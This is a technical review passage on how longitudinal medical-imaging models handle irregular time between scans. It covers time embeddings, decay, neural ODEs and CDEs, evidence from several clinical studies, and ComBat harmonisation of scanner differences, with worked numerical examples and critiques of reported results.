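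The latent Markov model had four states, which the team named low, emergent, established and critical risk. Because density falls over time, women mostly moved from critical towards low risk. A second model then estimated the chance of a diagnosis as

P(diagnosis) = P(detection | last density grade) × P(cancer | months in each state)

The team could not tell from the data how many cancers the mammograms missed, so it assumed three sets of detection rates. The table shows the factor by which each extra month in a state multiplies the odds of cancer, compared with a month at low risk.

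| Group | Detection at B / C / D | Emergent | Established | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overweight | 100% / 100% / 100% | 1.036 | 1.051 | 1.056 |
| Overweight | 80% / 60% / 40% | 1.056 | 1.076 | 1.085 |
| Overweight | 80% / 30% / 20% | 1.066 | 1.085 | 1.090 |
| Obese | 100% / 100% / 100% | 1.056 | 1.044 | 1.071 |
| Obese | 80% / 60% / 40% | 1.075 | 1.065 | 1.095 |
| Obese | 80% / 30% / 20% | 1.076 | 1.074 | 1.098 |

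Combined, these small factors mean that a year in the critical state multiplies an overweight woman's odds by 1.9 if mammograms find every cancer and by 2.8 under the strongest masking. Danisman and colleagues conclude that ignoring masking underestimates risk by up to about 75% for overweight women after menopause. That figure also includes the estimated effect of menopause, which is very imprecise. Under the strongest masking, menopause multiplies the odds by 7.1, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.5 to 25.2.

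The increase also depends on the assumed detection rates. With the lowest set of rates, the formula gives a woman with grade C at her last visit at most a 30% chance of a diagnosis. That seems low, given that 40% of all the women in the sample were diagnosed.

The hidden states also seem unlikely to separate risk from density. In the overweight group, one state always produces grade B, another always produces grade C, and the remaining two always produce grade D, so time in a state is nearly the same as time at a density grade. The team found that the last density grade did not significantly predict cancer once the model included the hidden states (p = 0.14). This is weak evidence of separation, since the states already contain most of the information about density.

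The number of states matters less, because the main results were similar with three, four or five. According to the paper's text, the five-state model had the best score on a standard measure of fit, but the three-state model has the best score in the paper's table.

The study addresses informative visits less than its title suggests. It does not model why women came when they did. It included only women with at least five density readings and no gap of more than 24 months, so they came quite regularly, every 14 months on average with a standard deviation of 1.45 months. Danisman and colleagues caution that their way of filling gaps may not work with longer or more irregular follow-up, or with measurements that change quickly.

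### Should a model use visit timing as a predictor?

The main argument for using scan timing is that a doctor's decision to recall a patient early is informative, so a model used only at centre A would be less accurate without it. The main argument against using it is that recall policies differ between centres and change over time. The model may also cause them to change, if doctors use its predictions to decide whom to recall.

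Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift*, tested both arguments in intensive care. They predicted deaths among 31,692 patients at one hospital from laboratory tests in the first 24 hours. Doctors order tests differently at weekends, so the team trained each model once on weekday patients and once on an equal number of weekend patients, then tested both versions on one set of weekend patients. The difference in C-index, a version of the AUC for the time until an event, shows how much performance a model loses when it is trained on weekdays and used at weekends.

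| Use of timing | Loss (standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| Recurrent network, no timing | 0.016 (0.012) |
| Last results plus number of tests | 0.017 (0.010) |
| Recurrent network with time gaps and missing-test indicators | 0.011 (0.009) |
| Same inputs, also trained to predict the next tests | 0.011 (0.009) |

When Jeanselme and colleagues ignored the day of admission and split the patients at random, timing information improved accuracy, and counting the tests worked about as well as any other approach. They conclude from the weekend experiment that ignoring timing makes models transfer worse, but the differences are too small to support this firmly. The loss is also measured as an absolute difference, so chance alone makes it greater than zero. The results still count against the common belief that leaving out timing makes a model safe to use in a new setting. One likely reason is that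 timing still determines which measurements exist, just as the number of scans in ADNI reflects the diagnosis even without the dates.

A change from weekdays to weekends at one hospital is also much milder than the change from centre A to centre B. For imaging models, it is safer to record why each patient returned, such as a new symptom or a nodule above a certain size, and give the model that reason. The reason is more likely than the interval to mean the same thing at another centre. An interval that reflects only a doctor's unrecorded suspicion may be a strong predictor, but developers have little reason to expect it to transfer.

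A model needs the interval between scans, Δt, to turn growth into a growth rate, so removing it is not a good solution. But a network that receives Δt can also use it as a sign of the doctor's suspicion, and ordinary training does not separate the two uses. At centre B, the growth rates would still be correct, but the three-month interval would no longer mean that a doctor was worried.

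## How can a model take account of the time between scans?

An interval-aware model receives the time between scans, Δt, and uses it in its computation. The simplest version takes Δt as one more input alongside the features that a network extracts from the images. Tapias Gomez, Kanata and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction of Rectal Cancer Regrowth from Longitudinal Endoscopy*, did this in TREX, a model that compares two endoscope photographs of the rectum to detect a tumour growing back after treatment. TREX expresses the interval as a fraction of two years and turns it into 32 numbers, each of the form

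φ(Δt) = max(0, wΔt + b)

The network learns w and b. With w = 2 and b = −0.5, for example, the number is zero for intervals of up to six months, 0.5 at one year and 1.5 at two. Several such numbers, each with its own w and b, let later layers respond differently to short and long gaps.

In this design, the network has to learn to approximate a growth rate from examples, because nothing forces it to divide the change between two images by the interval. Its training data may contain only a narrow range of intervals.

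### Time embeddings

For longer series, developers can attach a date to every scan. Many recent models use a transformer, a network that compares every item in a series with every other item. A transformer ignores the order of the items unless it also receives positional encodings, numbers that mark each item as first, second or third. *Design Choices for Multimodal Transformer Learning with Missing and Longitudinal Healthcare Data* (2026) points out that these numbers give the order of the scans but not the intervals between them.

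A time embedding uses the date instead of the position. In *Multi-view Integration Learning for Irregularly-sampled Clinical Time Series* (2021), the embedding consists of pairs of the form

sin(t / L^(2k/D)) and cos(t / L^(2k/D))

where t is the time of the measurement, L is the longest follow-up in the data, D is the number of features and k numbers the pairs from zero. The model adds these values to the features of each visit.

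For k = 0, the pair is simply sin t and cos t. The hypothetical patient in the first section had her third and fourth scans 4.19 and 5.20 years after her first. Their sines are almost the same (−0.87 and −0.88), but their cosines are −0.50 and 0.47, so the pair tells the dates apart. Pairs with a larger k change more slowly and separate dates that are further apart. Transformers compare items by multiplying their features and adding up the results, and for two dates this gives

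sin t₁ sin t₂ + cos t₁ cos t₂ = cos(t₁ − t₂)

The result depends only on the gap between the scans, so the network can respond to the interval directly.

Some models rescale the time between scans before using it. *Design Choices for Multimodal Transformer Learning* takes its logarithm, which preserves differences between short intervals and compresses long ones. Going from 3 to 6 months changes the logarithm by 0.69, while going from 60 to 63 months changes it by only 0.05. *Longitudinal 3D Foundation Modeling for Neoadjuvant Breast Cancer Response Prediction* (2026) gives its model the logarithm, the original time and the order of the scans.

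*A CNN-Transformer for Classification of Longitudinal 3D MRI Images* (2025) uses the square root of the time in months, on the assumption that older scans matter less for predicting liver cancer. It counts back from the date of diagnosis for patients who develop cancer and from the last recorded MRI for those who do not. A clinic cannot do this for a new patient because nobody knows the date of a future diagnosis. The different starting points could also help the model tell the two groups apart during testing.

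A model with time embeddings may still fail on a new follow-up schedule. *A Review of Longitudinal Radiology Report Generation* (2025) describes HERGen, which looks up each scan's time since the first scan in a table of learned embeddings. If a time never occurs in the training data, the model cannot learn its embedding. A formula can compute an embedding for any date, but the network may still respond wrongly to an unfamiliar value.

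### Giving older scans less weight

A transformer combines scans using attention weights, which determine how much each scan contributes. Developers can make these weights fall with time, for example by setting

weight of scan j ∝ exp(sⱼ − λΔⱼ)

where sⱼ measures how relevant the scan's content is, Δⱼ is its age relative to the latest scan and λ controls how quickly the weight falls. Suppose three scans are equally relevant and are 0, 1 and 3 years old. Without the time term, each gets a third of the weight. With λ = 0.5 per year, they get 55%, 33% and 12%. *DiffSight-Former* (2026) applies a related method to glaucoma, using a matrix of the intervals between all pairs of visits to adjust the attention weights.

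The Distanced LSTM (DLSTM), which Gao and colleagues tested on lung CT, applies a similar idea to a recurrent network. An LSTM has a memory C that it updates at every scan:

Cₜ = fₜCₜ₋₁ + iₜgₜ

Here gₜ is the new information, the input gate iₜ controls how much of it enters the memory, and the forget gate fₜ controls how much of the old memory remains. The DLSTM multiplies the gates by

D(d) = a × e^(−cd)

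where d is a scan's distance in time from the latest scan, and a and c are positive numbers that the network learns. The input gate uses the distance of the current scan and the forget gate uses that of the previous one. In a series of two scans, information from the earlier scan passes through both gates, so the model multiplies it by a²e^(−2cd). With a = 1 and c = 0.5 per year, 78% of its contribution remains if the scans are three months apart, 37% if they are a year apart and 5% if they are three years apart.

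These methods assume that older scans are less useful. That is often true for assessing the patient's current condition, but an older scan can be better for measuring a rate of change, because the longer interval reduces the effect of measurement noise. A model that gives very little weight to a three-year-old scan may lose its most reliable evidence of slow growth.

Time-distance transformers do not need this assumption. *Contrastive Patient-level Pretraining Enables Longitudinal and Multimodal Fusion* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) uses a version for lung cancer in which each scan's features include an embedding of the number of days since the earliest scan. The network learns how much weight to give each scan.

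### Fading the memory between visits

Another approach is to weaken the network's summary of the patient, h, during each gap:

h(t + Δt) = h(t) × e^(−λΔt)

With an exponential decay rate of λ = 0.3 per year, 74% of the summary remains after one year and 41% after three. *Neural Controlled Differential Equations for Irregular Time Series* (2020) describes two recurrent networks of this kind. GRU-Δt receives the time between scans as an extra input, and GRU-D adds a learned exponential decay.

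Exponential decay depends on the total time, not the number of steps. Fading the summary for one year and then for two gives the same result as fading it for three, since e^(−λ) × e^(−2λ) = e^(−3λ). A plain recurrent network lacks this property because each extra step changes its summary, even without a new scan.

The decay moves the summary towards zero when there is no new information. This suits measurements that tend to return to normal, such as a temporary rise in blood sugar. It suits brain shrinkage less well, because lost tissue does not grow back. The rest of the network can partly compensate, but the formula itself cannot represent a disease that keeps getting worse between scans.

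### Evolving the state with a differential equation

A neural ordinary differential equation, or neural ODE, learns how fast the patient's state changes:

dh/dt = f(h, t)

Here f is a neural network. To find the state at a later date, a numerical solver adds up the changes over the interval:

h(t₁) = h(t₀) + ∫ f(h, t) dt, from t₀ to t₁

In a real model, h is a list of abstract numbers, but suppose it is the volume of the hippocampus and the network has learned a loss of 2% a year. The hypothetical patient's hippocampus measured 3,560 mm³ on day 410. The equation predicts 3,348 mm³ on day 1,530, just over three years later. With a different f, the volume could fall slowly at first and then faster.

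In the basic form, the starting state determines the whole path, so later scans cannot correct it. *Latent ODEs for Irregularly-Sampled Time Series* (2019) offers two solutions. The ODE-RNN evolves the state until the next scan and then updates it with a recurrent network:

h′ = solution of the ODE after Δt, starting from the previous h
h = g(h′, x)

where x is the new scan and g is the recurrent update. The patient's hippocampus actually measured 3,290 mm³ on day 1,530, so the update would move the prediction some way towards that value. The Latent ODE instead reads all the scans first, estimates a starting state from them and computes a single path from there.

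Neither solution removes scanner effects. The patient changed scanner between these two visits, so an ODE-RNN without scanner information as input would treat any offset between the machines as information about her brain.

A neural controlled differential equation (neural CDE) lets the scans influence the state throughout the interval. It first draws a smooth path X through the scan features and then solves

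dh = f(h) dX

Using dates to draw the path is not enough to make this model sensitive to the rate of change. If X is a single number, such as the volume of a growing nodule, dividing by dX gives dh/dX = f(h), and time disappears from the equation. A nodule that grows by 25% in 90 days then leads to the same state as one that grows by 25% in a year. Including time as one of the path's coordinates lets the model distinguish the two.

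Differential equations also assume that patients in the same state change in the same way, unless the model receives other information about them. A treatment between scans can break this assumption. The solver also adds computation, because it evaluates f many times in each interval. *Improved Batching Strategy For Irregular Time-Series ODE* (2022) explains that the usual way of training an ODE-RNN on several patients at once makes the model stop at every date when any of them has a measurement. For 32 patients with four scans each, that can mean 128 dates instead of four.

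### More scans or known dates?

An interval-aware model may outperform a single-scan model because it uses more images, because it uses their dates, or both. Separating these gains requires comparing three versions of the model, one with only the latest scan, one with several scans but no dates, and one with several scans and their dates, but few studies report all three.

On the yearly trial scans described earlier, the DLSTM did slightly better than both an ordinary LSTM and the tLSTM, which also receives the intervals between scans. The intervals are unlikely to explain the DLSTM's advantage, because they were nearly all the same length. A more likely reason is that its formula also gives the latest scan more weight. On clinical scans taken at irregular intervals, the DLSTM and the tLSTM had almost equal AUCs, both well above the LSTM's. Receiving the intervals therefore seems to have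 mattered more than how the model used them.

Gao and colleagues also trained and tested the models on the clinical data alone. Two thirds of the 1,420 people had only one scan, so the team entered that scan twice and set the time between the two to zero. The duplicated scans may have introduced a clue to the diagnosis. In the group where cancer was common, 19% of people had more than one scan, compared with 43% in the group where it was rare, so a network could partly tell the groups apart by whether its two inputs were identical.

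The single-scan results are also an imperfect baseline. The team trained the two-scan models on the new data but did not retrain the existing single-scan model, so the comparison probably exaggerates the gain from the second scan.

Rakez, Louis and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test of the value of earlier images in *The LongiMam model for improved breast cancer risk prediction using longitudinal mammograms*, using data from 26,760 American women who each had at least five screening visits. LongiMam extracts features from each mammogram, subtracts those of one breast from those of the other, and passes the differences to a recurrent network in order of visit. The model does not receive the visit dates.

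The table shows the AUCs from these studies and two others. For TREX, "latest scan" means the latest photograph.

| Study | Latest scan only | Several scans, no dates | Several scans with dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, clinical CT | 0.890 | 0.903 | 0.912 |
| Li and colleagues, yearly screening CT | 0.877 | – | 0.861 |
| Rakez and colleagues, mammograms | 0.767 | 0.764 to 0.770 | – |
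| Tapias Gomez and colleagues, at detection | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Tapias Gomez and colleagues, 3 months earlier | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Tapias Gomez and colleagues, 6 months earlier | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.88 |

Earlier mammograms barely improved LongiMam's predictions. The best AUC, with three previous visits, was only 0.003 higher than with the current mammogram alone, and with four previous visits the AUC was slightly lower. Rakez and colleagues nevertheless write that previous mammograms consistently improved prediction. Only about 68 women in the test set had cancer, so the confidence intervals extend about 0.06 either side of each AUC, and a modest benefit remains possible.

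The task also left little room for improvement because, for women with cancer, the current mammogram was the one on which radiologists had found a suspicious lesion. When the team used only earlier mammograms, which radiologists had judged clear, the AUC was 0.644 with one previous visit and 0.674 with two. Adding a third and fourth visit did not improve it further.

LongiMam cannot show whether giving the model scan dates would have helped. Most visits were about a year apart, although a quarter of the women had waited at least 1.84 years before their current visit. Rakez and colleagues suggest that future versions should handle irregular intervals.

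The lung cancer model of Li and colleagues performed slightly worse with up to three dated scans than with only the latest. The test set had 94 people with cancer, so the difference of 0.016 in AUC could easily be due to chance. The scans came from a trial with yearly screening, which limited what the dates could add. The AUC rose to 0.895 when the model was pretrained to match each person's scans with clinical information, such as smoking history, and then used both for prediction.

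TREX shows the largest gain from scan dates. Tapias Gomez and colleagues used 2,266 images from 194 patients to test how well the model could identify regrowth before doctors did. Six months before detection, adding a second image raised the AUC by 0.04, and adding the interval between the images (Δt) raised it by another 0.08. The 0.08 gain is a direct test of the value of Δt, because the version without dates was otherwise the same as TREX. The 0.04 gain is less direct evidence for the value of a second image, because the single-image model also had a simpler design.

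However, the interval may have indicated the outcome as well as the speed of change. The team followed patients without regrowth for two years, so an image taken six months before the end of their follow-up dates from around month 18. For a patient whose tumour returned at month 12, the corresponding image dates from month 6. A short interval was therefore a sign of regrowth regardless of what the images showed. This clue may be useful in practice, because a patient who has gone 18 months without regrowth has less of the two-year risk period left, but a gain from it does not show that the model learned to measure change over time. Testing a model that received only the interval would show how much of the gain came from this clue. The study also used photographs from only one type of endoscope and had no external validation.

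Giving the time between scans to models that predict or represent images has had mixed results. *CRONOS* (2025) predicts future scans from earlier ones. Using real dates improved its forecasts for irregular series, especially compared with a version that received no time information, but a version that rounded the dates to a regular grid did nearly as well. *Stochastic Siamese MAE Pretraining for Longitudinal Medical Images* (2025) tested time encodings on retinal scans and brain MRI. In one of its comparisons, models pretrained without time encodings had the best results on all three measures.

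### CNODE and ImProNCDE

Two patients can have scans at the same intervals but be at different stages of a disease, or progress at different speeds. CNODE, the Parkinson's disease model of Wang and colleagues, therefore converts the calendar time t into a disease time:

disease time = τ + γ(t − t₁)

where t₁ is the date of the first scan, τ is the patient's estimated stage at that scan and γ is the estimated speed of progression. A patient with τ = 2 and γ = 0.5 reaches disease time 3 after two years, while one with τ = 1 and γ = 2 gets there after one. AD Course Map, a statistical model of Alzheimer's disease, uses a similar idea. CNODE estimates τ and γ from the patient's age, sex and brain volumes at the first visit, then solves a neural ODE in disease time to predict the thickness of the cortex.

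In tests on 161 patients, CNODE explained 82.6% of the variation in thickness, compared with 79.1% for a plain neural ODE and 81.1% for a GRU, a common recurrent network that treated all visits as a year apart. Modelling time as continuous did not by itself improve on the GRU on this measure. CNODE's advantage over the plain neural ODE probably comes from its estimates of stage and speed, or from the extra training that aligned patients with similar brains.

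The experiment provides little evidence about the value of a longer history. Only 50 patients had three scans and the other 111 had two, so for most patients a model could only predict the second scan from the first. Thickness differs much more between brain regions and people than it changes in a year, so using the first scan's values as the prediction might also explain much of the variation, but the study did not test this.

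ImProNCDE applies a neural CDE to eye images. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ImProNCDE*, argue that a smooth path cannot represent sudden changes, such as swelling that clears after an injection. At each visit, their model therefore compares the new image features x with those it expected from its predicted state, then corrects the state:

r = x − Wh
h_new = h + βAr

W converts the state into image features, A converts the error r into a change of state, and β controls the size of the correction. If a feature has an expected value of 0.6 and an observed value of 1.0, the error is 0.4. With β = 0.1 and A = 1, the state changes by 0.04. The model then moves the state towards learned prototypes that represent typical outcomes.

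ImProNCDE had the highest AUC on all three of the study's datasets. It scored 0.896 for the outcome of treatment for diabetic eye disease in Shanghai, compared with 0.859 for a GRU. It scored 0.849 for whether patients with diabetic swelling of the retina needed more injections, compared with the GRU's 0.830, and 0.712 for glaucoma progression, compared with 0.641.

The glaucoma result is much weaker than it looks. The published percentages fit a test set of 39 eyes, of which only five got worse, and imply that ImProNCDE identified two of the five. Its reported accuracy was 89.7%, compared with 74.6% for a plain recurrent network. But the recurrent network's precision and recall imply an accuracy of 84.6%, so 74.6% is probably a misprint. If so, ImProNCDE classified only two more eyes correctly than the recurrent network did.

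Another problem is that some of the models in the Shanghai comparison table may have been tested on different patients. The study describes a test set of 93 people, but the accuracies of seven rival models, including the GRU, correspond to whole numbers of people out of 187, not out of 93.

None of the experiments shows that ImProNCDE benefits from dates. Wang and colleagues removed the corrections and the prototypes in turn, but they did not remove the dates or test a version with only the latest scan. Without the corrections, the F1 score on the Shanghai data fell from 71.5% to 35.9%, far below the GRU's 69.2%. Either the continuous path was of little use on its own, or the reduced model trained badly. The paper's equations also define the path using image features and do not list time as a coordinate. If the model uses the standard form of a neural CDE, the speed of change largely cancels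 out, as in the nodule example.

### R-TNAG and missing visits

R-TNAG, the Alzheimer's model of Hong and colleagues, combines most of these ideas. It takes brain MRI and three cognitive test scores and predicts whether a person is cognitively normal, mildly impaired or has Alzheimer's disease. Between visits, the state follows

h(t₁) = h(t₀) + ∫ ε f(h, t) dt, from t₀ to t₁

where a small network computes ε from the patient's age. Doubling ε makes the state change twice as fast. At each visit, a recurrent network with attention updates the state. The model represents the features as matrices in a curved mathematical space, which is meant to preserve the relationships between them.

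The main evidence for robustness comes from an experiment with missing data. About 39% of the data were already missing over five years of follow-up, and Hong and colleagues removed more to simulate less frequent visits. The table shows the mAUC of R-TNAG and four of the models it was compared with. Like R-TNAG, LaTiM and ODE-RGRU are continuous-time models.

| Share missing | GRU | ODE-RNN | LaTiM | ODE-RGRU | R-TNAG |
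|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39.2% | 0.634 | 0.705 | 0.708 | 0.684 | 0.958 |
| 49.2% | 0.717 | 0.705 | 0.708 | 0.660 | 0.951 |
| 69.2% | 0.718 | 0.685 | 0.710 | 0.644 | 0.943 |
| 89.2% | 0.664 | 0.650 | 0.732 | 0.737 | 0.927 |

R-TNAG's mAUC fell by only 0.031 when the share of missing data rose to 89.2%. But the extra gaps were artificial, whereas real patients often miss visits because of their health. The data cover nine possible time points, so 89.2% missing leaves about one visit per person on average, and hardly any intervals for a time-aware model to use. The result mostly shows that a single visit, with its cognitive scores, is enough to predict the diagnosis well. Nguyen and colleagues found much the same with a simpler recurrent network, as described earlier.

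The competing models' results are hard to trust. ODE-RNN and LaTiM each have the same results with 39.2% and 49.2% of the data missing, to four decimal places, including the standard deviations and the errors for cognitive scores. Removing more data should change at least some digits, so the results may have been copied by mistake, or the models may not have received the reduced data. LaTiM and ODE-RGRU also had their best results with the most data missing. An LSTM scored only 0.602 with the least data missing, although the network of Nguyen and colleagues reached 0.878 on ADNI even without the patient's previous diagnoses. The two studies used different inputs and tests, but such a large gap suggests that the competing models were poorly tuned.

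Hong and colleagues also replaced parts of R-TNAG to test how much each contributed. Using a plain neural ODE instead of the time-aware version reduced the mAUC from 0.958 to 0.951, a drop much smaller than the standard deviations between test groups (0.022 and 0.035). Replacing the learned image features with standard MRI measurements reduced it to 0.897. Most of R-TNAG's measured advantage therefore comes from the learned image features, not from the time-aware part of its equation.

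R-TNAG was less robust to data from a later phase of ADNI than to artificial gaps within one dataset. When the team trained it on the first phase and tested it on ADNI2, its mAUC fell from 0.951 to 0.848, while that of ODE-RGRU, an older model, rose from 0.840 to 0.879. R-TNAG still had the higher F1 score on ADNI2, at 0.672 compared with 0.625, but this was down from 0.838 on the first phase.

### When are simple methods enough?

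A model gains little from scan dates if all scans are about the same time apart in both training and use. If there are only two scans, a sensible starting point is to add the time between them (Δt) as an input or calculate a growth rate directly. With a differential equation, infinitely many curves can fit two points, and the data from one patient cannot show which is right. For longer histories, a classifier can use a few summary features, such as the latest value and the time since it was measured, as the L2C method does.

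Rounding dates to a regular grid can also work when a disease changes slowly, as Nguyen and colleagues found with steps of up to six months. If some scans are very close together, the grid needs shorter steps, which require more computation. A grid with three-day steps needs about 600 steps to cover five years, even for a patient with only four scans. *CRONOS* notes that the computation a continuous-time model needs depends instead on the number of scans.

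Evidence from outside imaging suggests that differential equations help more with some kinds of data than others. *Physiome-ODE* (Klötergens, Yalavarthi and colleagues, 2025) compared four models based on differential equations with a baseline that gives the same forecast for every future date. Of the four datasets that researchers usually use, three contain hospital records. The baseline beat all four models on two of these and was about level with the best model on the third. It lost clearly only on the fourth dataset, which contains climate data. Klötergens and colleagues suggest that hospital records may lack information that the forecasts require. For example, nobody can predict blood sugar well without knowing what the patient has eaten.

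The team then generated 50 datasets from equations that biologists had published for real processes, such as the activity of cells. It created 2,000 series for each dataset, removed 80% of the measurements at random and added noise. A differential-equation model called LinODEnet had the best average rank and came first on 25 datasets. In one case its error was 0.084, against 0.742 for the constant forecast. The constant forecast still had the lowest error on 15 datasets. Some of these were too hard for any model, and others were so easy that a constant was enough.

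These conditions favour differential equations, because the data follow one and each dataset has thousands of examples. Most longitudinal imaging studies have two to four scans per patient, and treatments or scanner changes can interrupt the trend. A continuous-time model is more likely to be worth using when patients have many scans at very uneven intervals, when the disease can change course between scans, or when doctors need a forecast for any date. Even then, developers should compare it with the same model without dates and with a simple model that takes Δt as an input.

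## Can measurements from different centres be put on one scale?

If a patient's scanner changes between two scans, an interval-aware model treats the offset between the machines as part of the patient's rate of change. Researchers therefore often harmonise the measurements before giving them to a model. The most common method, ComBat, comes from genetics, where it corrects for differences between laboratory batches. It adjusts each number in a table, such as the volume of a brain region, to what a common scanner might have measured. It does not change the images themselves, so it cannot help a network that takes images as input.

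A method can remove all differences between scanners but also erase real differences between patients. Even if it preserves the real differences, a model trained on the adjusted measurements may predict no better at a new centre. Most studies of ComBat test whether the scanner differences are gone. Fewer test whether the biological differences remain, and very few test prediction at a new centre.

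### How ComBat adjusts a value

Hu, Lucas and colleagues (2023), in *DeepComBat*, set out the ComBat model. For one brain region, it is

y = α + xβ + γ + δε

where y is the measured value, α is the region's average, x is recorded information about the person, such as age and sex, and β is the effect of that information. The offset γ shifts every value from a scanner up or down. The leftover variation between people is ε, and δ stretches or shrinks it. Each scanner has its own γ and δ for each region.

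If m = α + xβ is the value expected for someone of that age and sex, the adjustment is

adjusted y = (y − m − γ)/δ + m

The hippocampus of the hypothetical patient in the first section measured 3,290 mm³ on day 1,530, in her first scan on the new machine. Suppose the model predicts 3,400 mm³ for a woman of her age, and estimates that the new machine reads 130 mm³ low (γ = −130) and increases the spread between people by 10% (δ = 1.1). Her measurement is 110 mm³ below the prediction. Removing the offset puts it 20 mm³ above, and dividing by 1.1 reduces this to 18 mm³, so the adjusted volume is 3,418 mm³.

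If the old machine needs no adjustment, her loss since day 410 is now 142 mm³, or 46 mm³ a year. That is almost the same as her earlier rate of 45 mm³ a year, so the apparent acceleration has gone. But if the new machine was accurate and her disease really had sped up, the same arithmetic would have hidden the acceleration, so the conclusion depends on the estimate of γ.

### Small centres

Some scanners in a large cohort contribute only a handful of scans, and one unusual patient can then distort the estimate of γ. ComBat deals with this through empirical Bayes estimation, which uses a scanner's effects on all the other regions to steady its estimate for any one of them. In standardised units, the estimate is

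γ* = wγ̂ + (1 − w)γ̄, with w = nτ²/(nτ² + δ²)

Here γ̂ is the offset calculated from this region alone, γ̄ is the scanner's average offset over all regions, τ² is how much its offsets vary between regions, and n is the number of scans.

Suppose that a scanner appears to raise one region by 0.8 standard deviations but raises regions by only 0.2 on average, with τ² = 0.1 and δ² = 1. With five scans, w is 0.33 and the estimate drops to 0.4. With 100 scans, w is 0.91 and the estimate is 0.75. ComBat treats δ in a similar way. Adding the scanner to a regression as one more variable does not pull uncertain estimates towards the average like this, and it does not correct differences in spread.

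The method assumes that a scanner affects all the measurements in the table in a broadly similar way. Researchers therefore usually harmonise volumes, thicknesses and other types of measurement separately, but a scanner may affect even the volumes of two structures differently.

### Longitudinal ComBat

Ordinary ComBat treats four scans of one woman as scans of four different people. Beer, Tustison and colleagues (2020), in *Longitudinal ComBat*, added a term for each person:

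y = α + xβ + η + γ + δε

where η is how far the person's usual level lies above or below what the model expects, and x now includes the time since the first visit. The adjustment subtracts η before dividing by δ and adds it back afterwards.

This matters when someone changes scanner. Suppose one machine happened to scan a more varied group of people, so ordinary ComBat gives it a δ of 1.1 and another machine a δ of 1. If a man's hippocampus is 500 mm³ larger than expected, ComBat keeps the full difference on the second machine but reduces it to 455 mm³ on the first. Switching machines would appear to change his hippocampus by 45 mm³, around a year's shrinkage in the hypothetical patient. Longitudinal ComBat puts the 500 mm³ into η and rescales only the variation between his own visits.

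Beer and colleagues applied longitudinal ComBat to cortical thickness in 663 participants from the first phase of ADNI. All 62 regions showed significant offsets between scanners. In every region, the scanner explained the measurements better than the centre did, so adjusting only by centre would have left some scanner differences uncorrected. In simulations, longitudinal ComBat detected change over time more often than ordinary ComBat did. It also controlled false positives better than an analysis of unadjusted data that included the scanner as a variable.

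The method needs at least two scans from every scanner, so the team left out 16 of the 142 scanners in the ADNI data that had only one. It also works best if some people have scans on more than one machine, because their own usual level then serves as a common reference. The basic version gives each person their own level but not their own rate of change. If someone declines faster than others with the same diagnosis, the extra decline counts as leftover variation, and the method rescales it along with the noise.

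### When scanner and disease coincide

ComBat can separate a scanner's effect from a disease's effect only if each scanner has been used on both ill and healthy people. Suppose that dementia reduces hippocampal volume from 3,600 to 3,000 mm³ and that two centres have identical scanners. Centre A scans 90 healthy people and 10 with dementia, and centre B scans 10 healthy people and 90 with dementia. The average volume is 3,540 mm³ at A and 3,060 mm³ at B, and the difference is due entirely to the different proportions of people with dementia.

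If the model does not include diagnosis, ComBat treats the 480 mm³ gap between the centres as a scanner effect and shifts both centres' averages to 3,300 mm³. Across the two centres, healthy people then average 3,408 mm³ and people with dementia 3,192 mm³. The difference between the two groups shrinks from 600 to 216 mm³, although there was no scanner effect to remove.

Including diagnosis in x solves the problem here, because the model can compare ill and healthy people within each centre. That comparison is impossible if centre A has only healthy people and centre B has only people with dementia. A 600 mm³ difference between the centres could then be due to the offset, the disease or any mix of the two, and all of these explanations fit the data equally well.

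The same thing happens when everyone has their first scan on the old machine and their second on the new one. If the interval between scans is also the same for everyone, adding a term for each person does not separate the effect of the scanner from change over time.

Uneven follow-up can help separate the rate of loss from the offset. If people who return after five years have lost 6% and those who return after seven have lost 8%, the rate is 1% a year and the offset accounts for the other 1%. This assumes that the rate is constant and that the follow-up interval is unrelated to health. If sicker patients return sooner, the estimate of γ includes some of the loss caused by their disease.

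Age causes a milder version of the problem, since one centre may study younger people than another. Desai, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonization of Longitudinal Multi‐Scanner Neuroimaging Data With Nonlinear Biological Associations*, tested adjustment methods on measurements that do not change with age in a straight line. They simulated 200 people with five scans each, divided between two scanners. Longitudinal ComBat accounts for repeated scans of the same person but assumes straight lines, while ComBat-GAM allows curves but treats each scan as if it came from a different person. They compared these with a new method that allows curves and accounts for repeated scans. The table shows the share of scanner effects that were still significant after each adjustment, for a measurement that falls increasingly fast with age.

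| Method | Offsets remaining | Differences in spread remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Longitudinal ComBat | 89% | 7% |
| ComBat-GAM | 0% | 90% |
| New method | 0% | 12% |

When ageing patterns were curved, longitudinal ComBat even created offsets where there had been none, although both scanners covered the whole age range from 10 to 90. The new method, despite its extra flexibility, did about as well as longitudinal ComBat when ageing followed a straight line.

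The team then combined 250 ADNI participants with 254 from the Baltimore Longitudinal Study of Aging. Before adjustment, 13 of 20 brain regions differed significantly between the studies, and afterwards none did. The 20 regions had seemed to follow a curve, which suits the new method. It is also unclear how much of the difference came from scanners. The Baltimore study follows healthy volunteers from the age of 27, whereas ADNI recruits many people with impairment. The model included diagnosis and age, but it would remove any other difference between the two groups as if it were a study effect.

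### The travelling-subject study

Travelling-subject studies, in which the same people are scanned on several machines, can show whether an adjustment is right. *Validation of cross-sectional and longitudinal ComBat harmonization methods for magnetic resonance imaging* (Richter, Winzeck and colleagues, 2022) used 161 scans of 73 healthy volunteers, taken on four machines at two sites, Cambridge and Turku (Finland).

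The team measured brain volumes and cortical thickness, which they call structural measures. They also used diffusion MRI, which tracks how water moves in tissue, to measure mean diffusivity (how freely the water moves) and fractional anisotropy (how strongly its movement is aligned in one direction). All structural scans used the same settings on Siemens 3-tesla machines. The diffusion scans used five different protocols, and the team counted each combination of site, machine and protocol as a separate scanner.

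One part of the study compared pairs of scans taken less than 180 days apart. For structural measures, 62 people had both scans on the same scanner and 23 had them on different scanners. Two scans from the same scanner differ because of ordinary noise, so the scanner effect is any additional difference between scans from different scanners. Structural measures showed no significant scanner effect in any region. Diffusion measures showed a significant effect in most regions, which ComBat reduced in the white matter of the upper brain and removed everywhere else.

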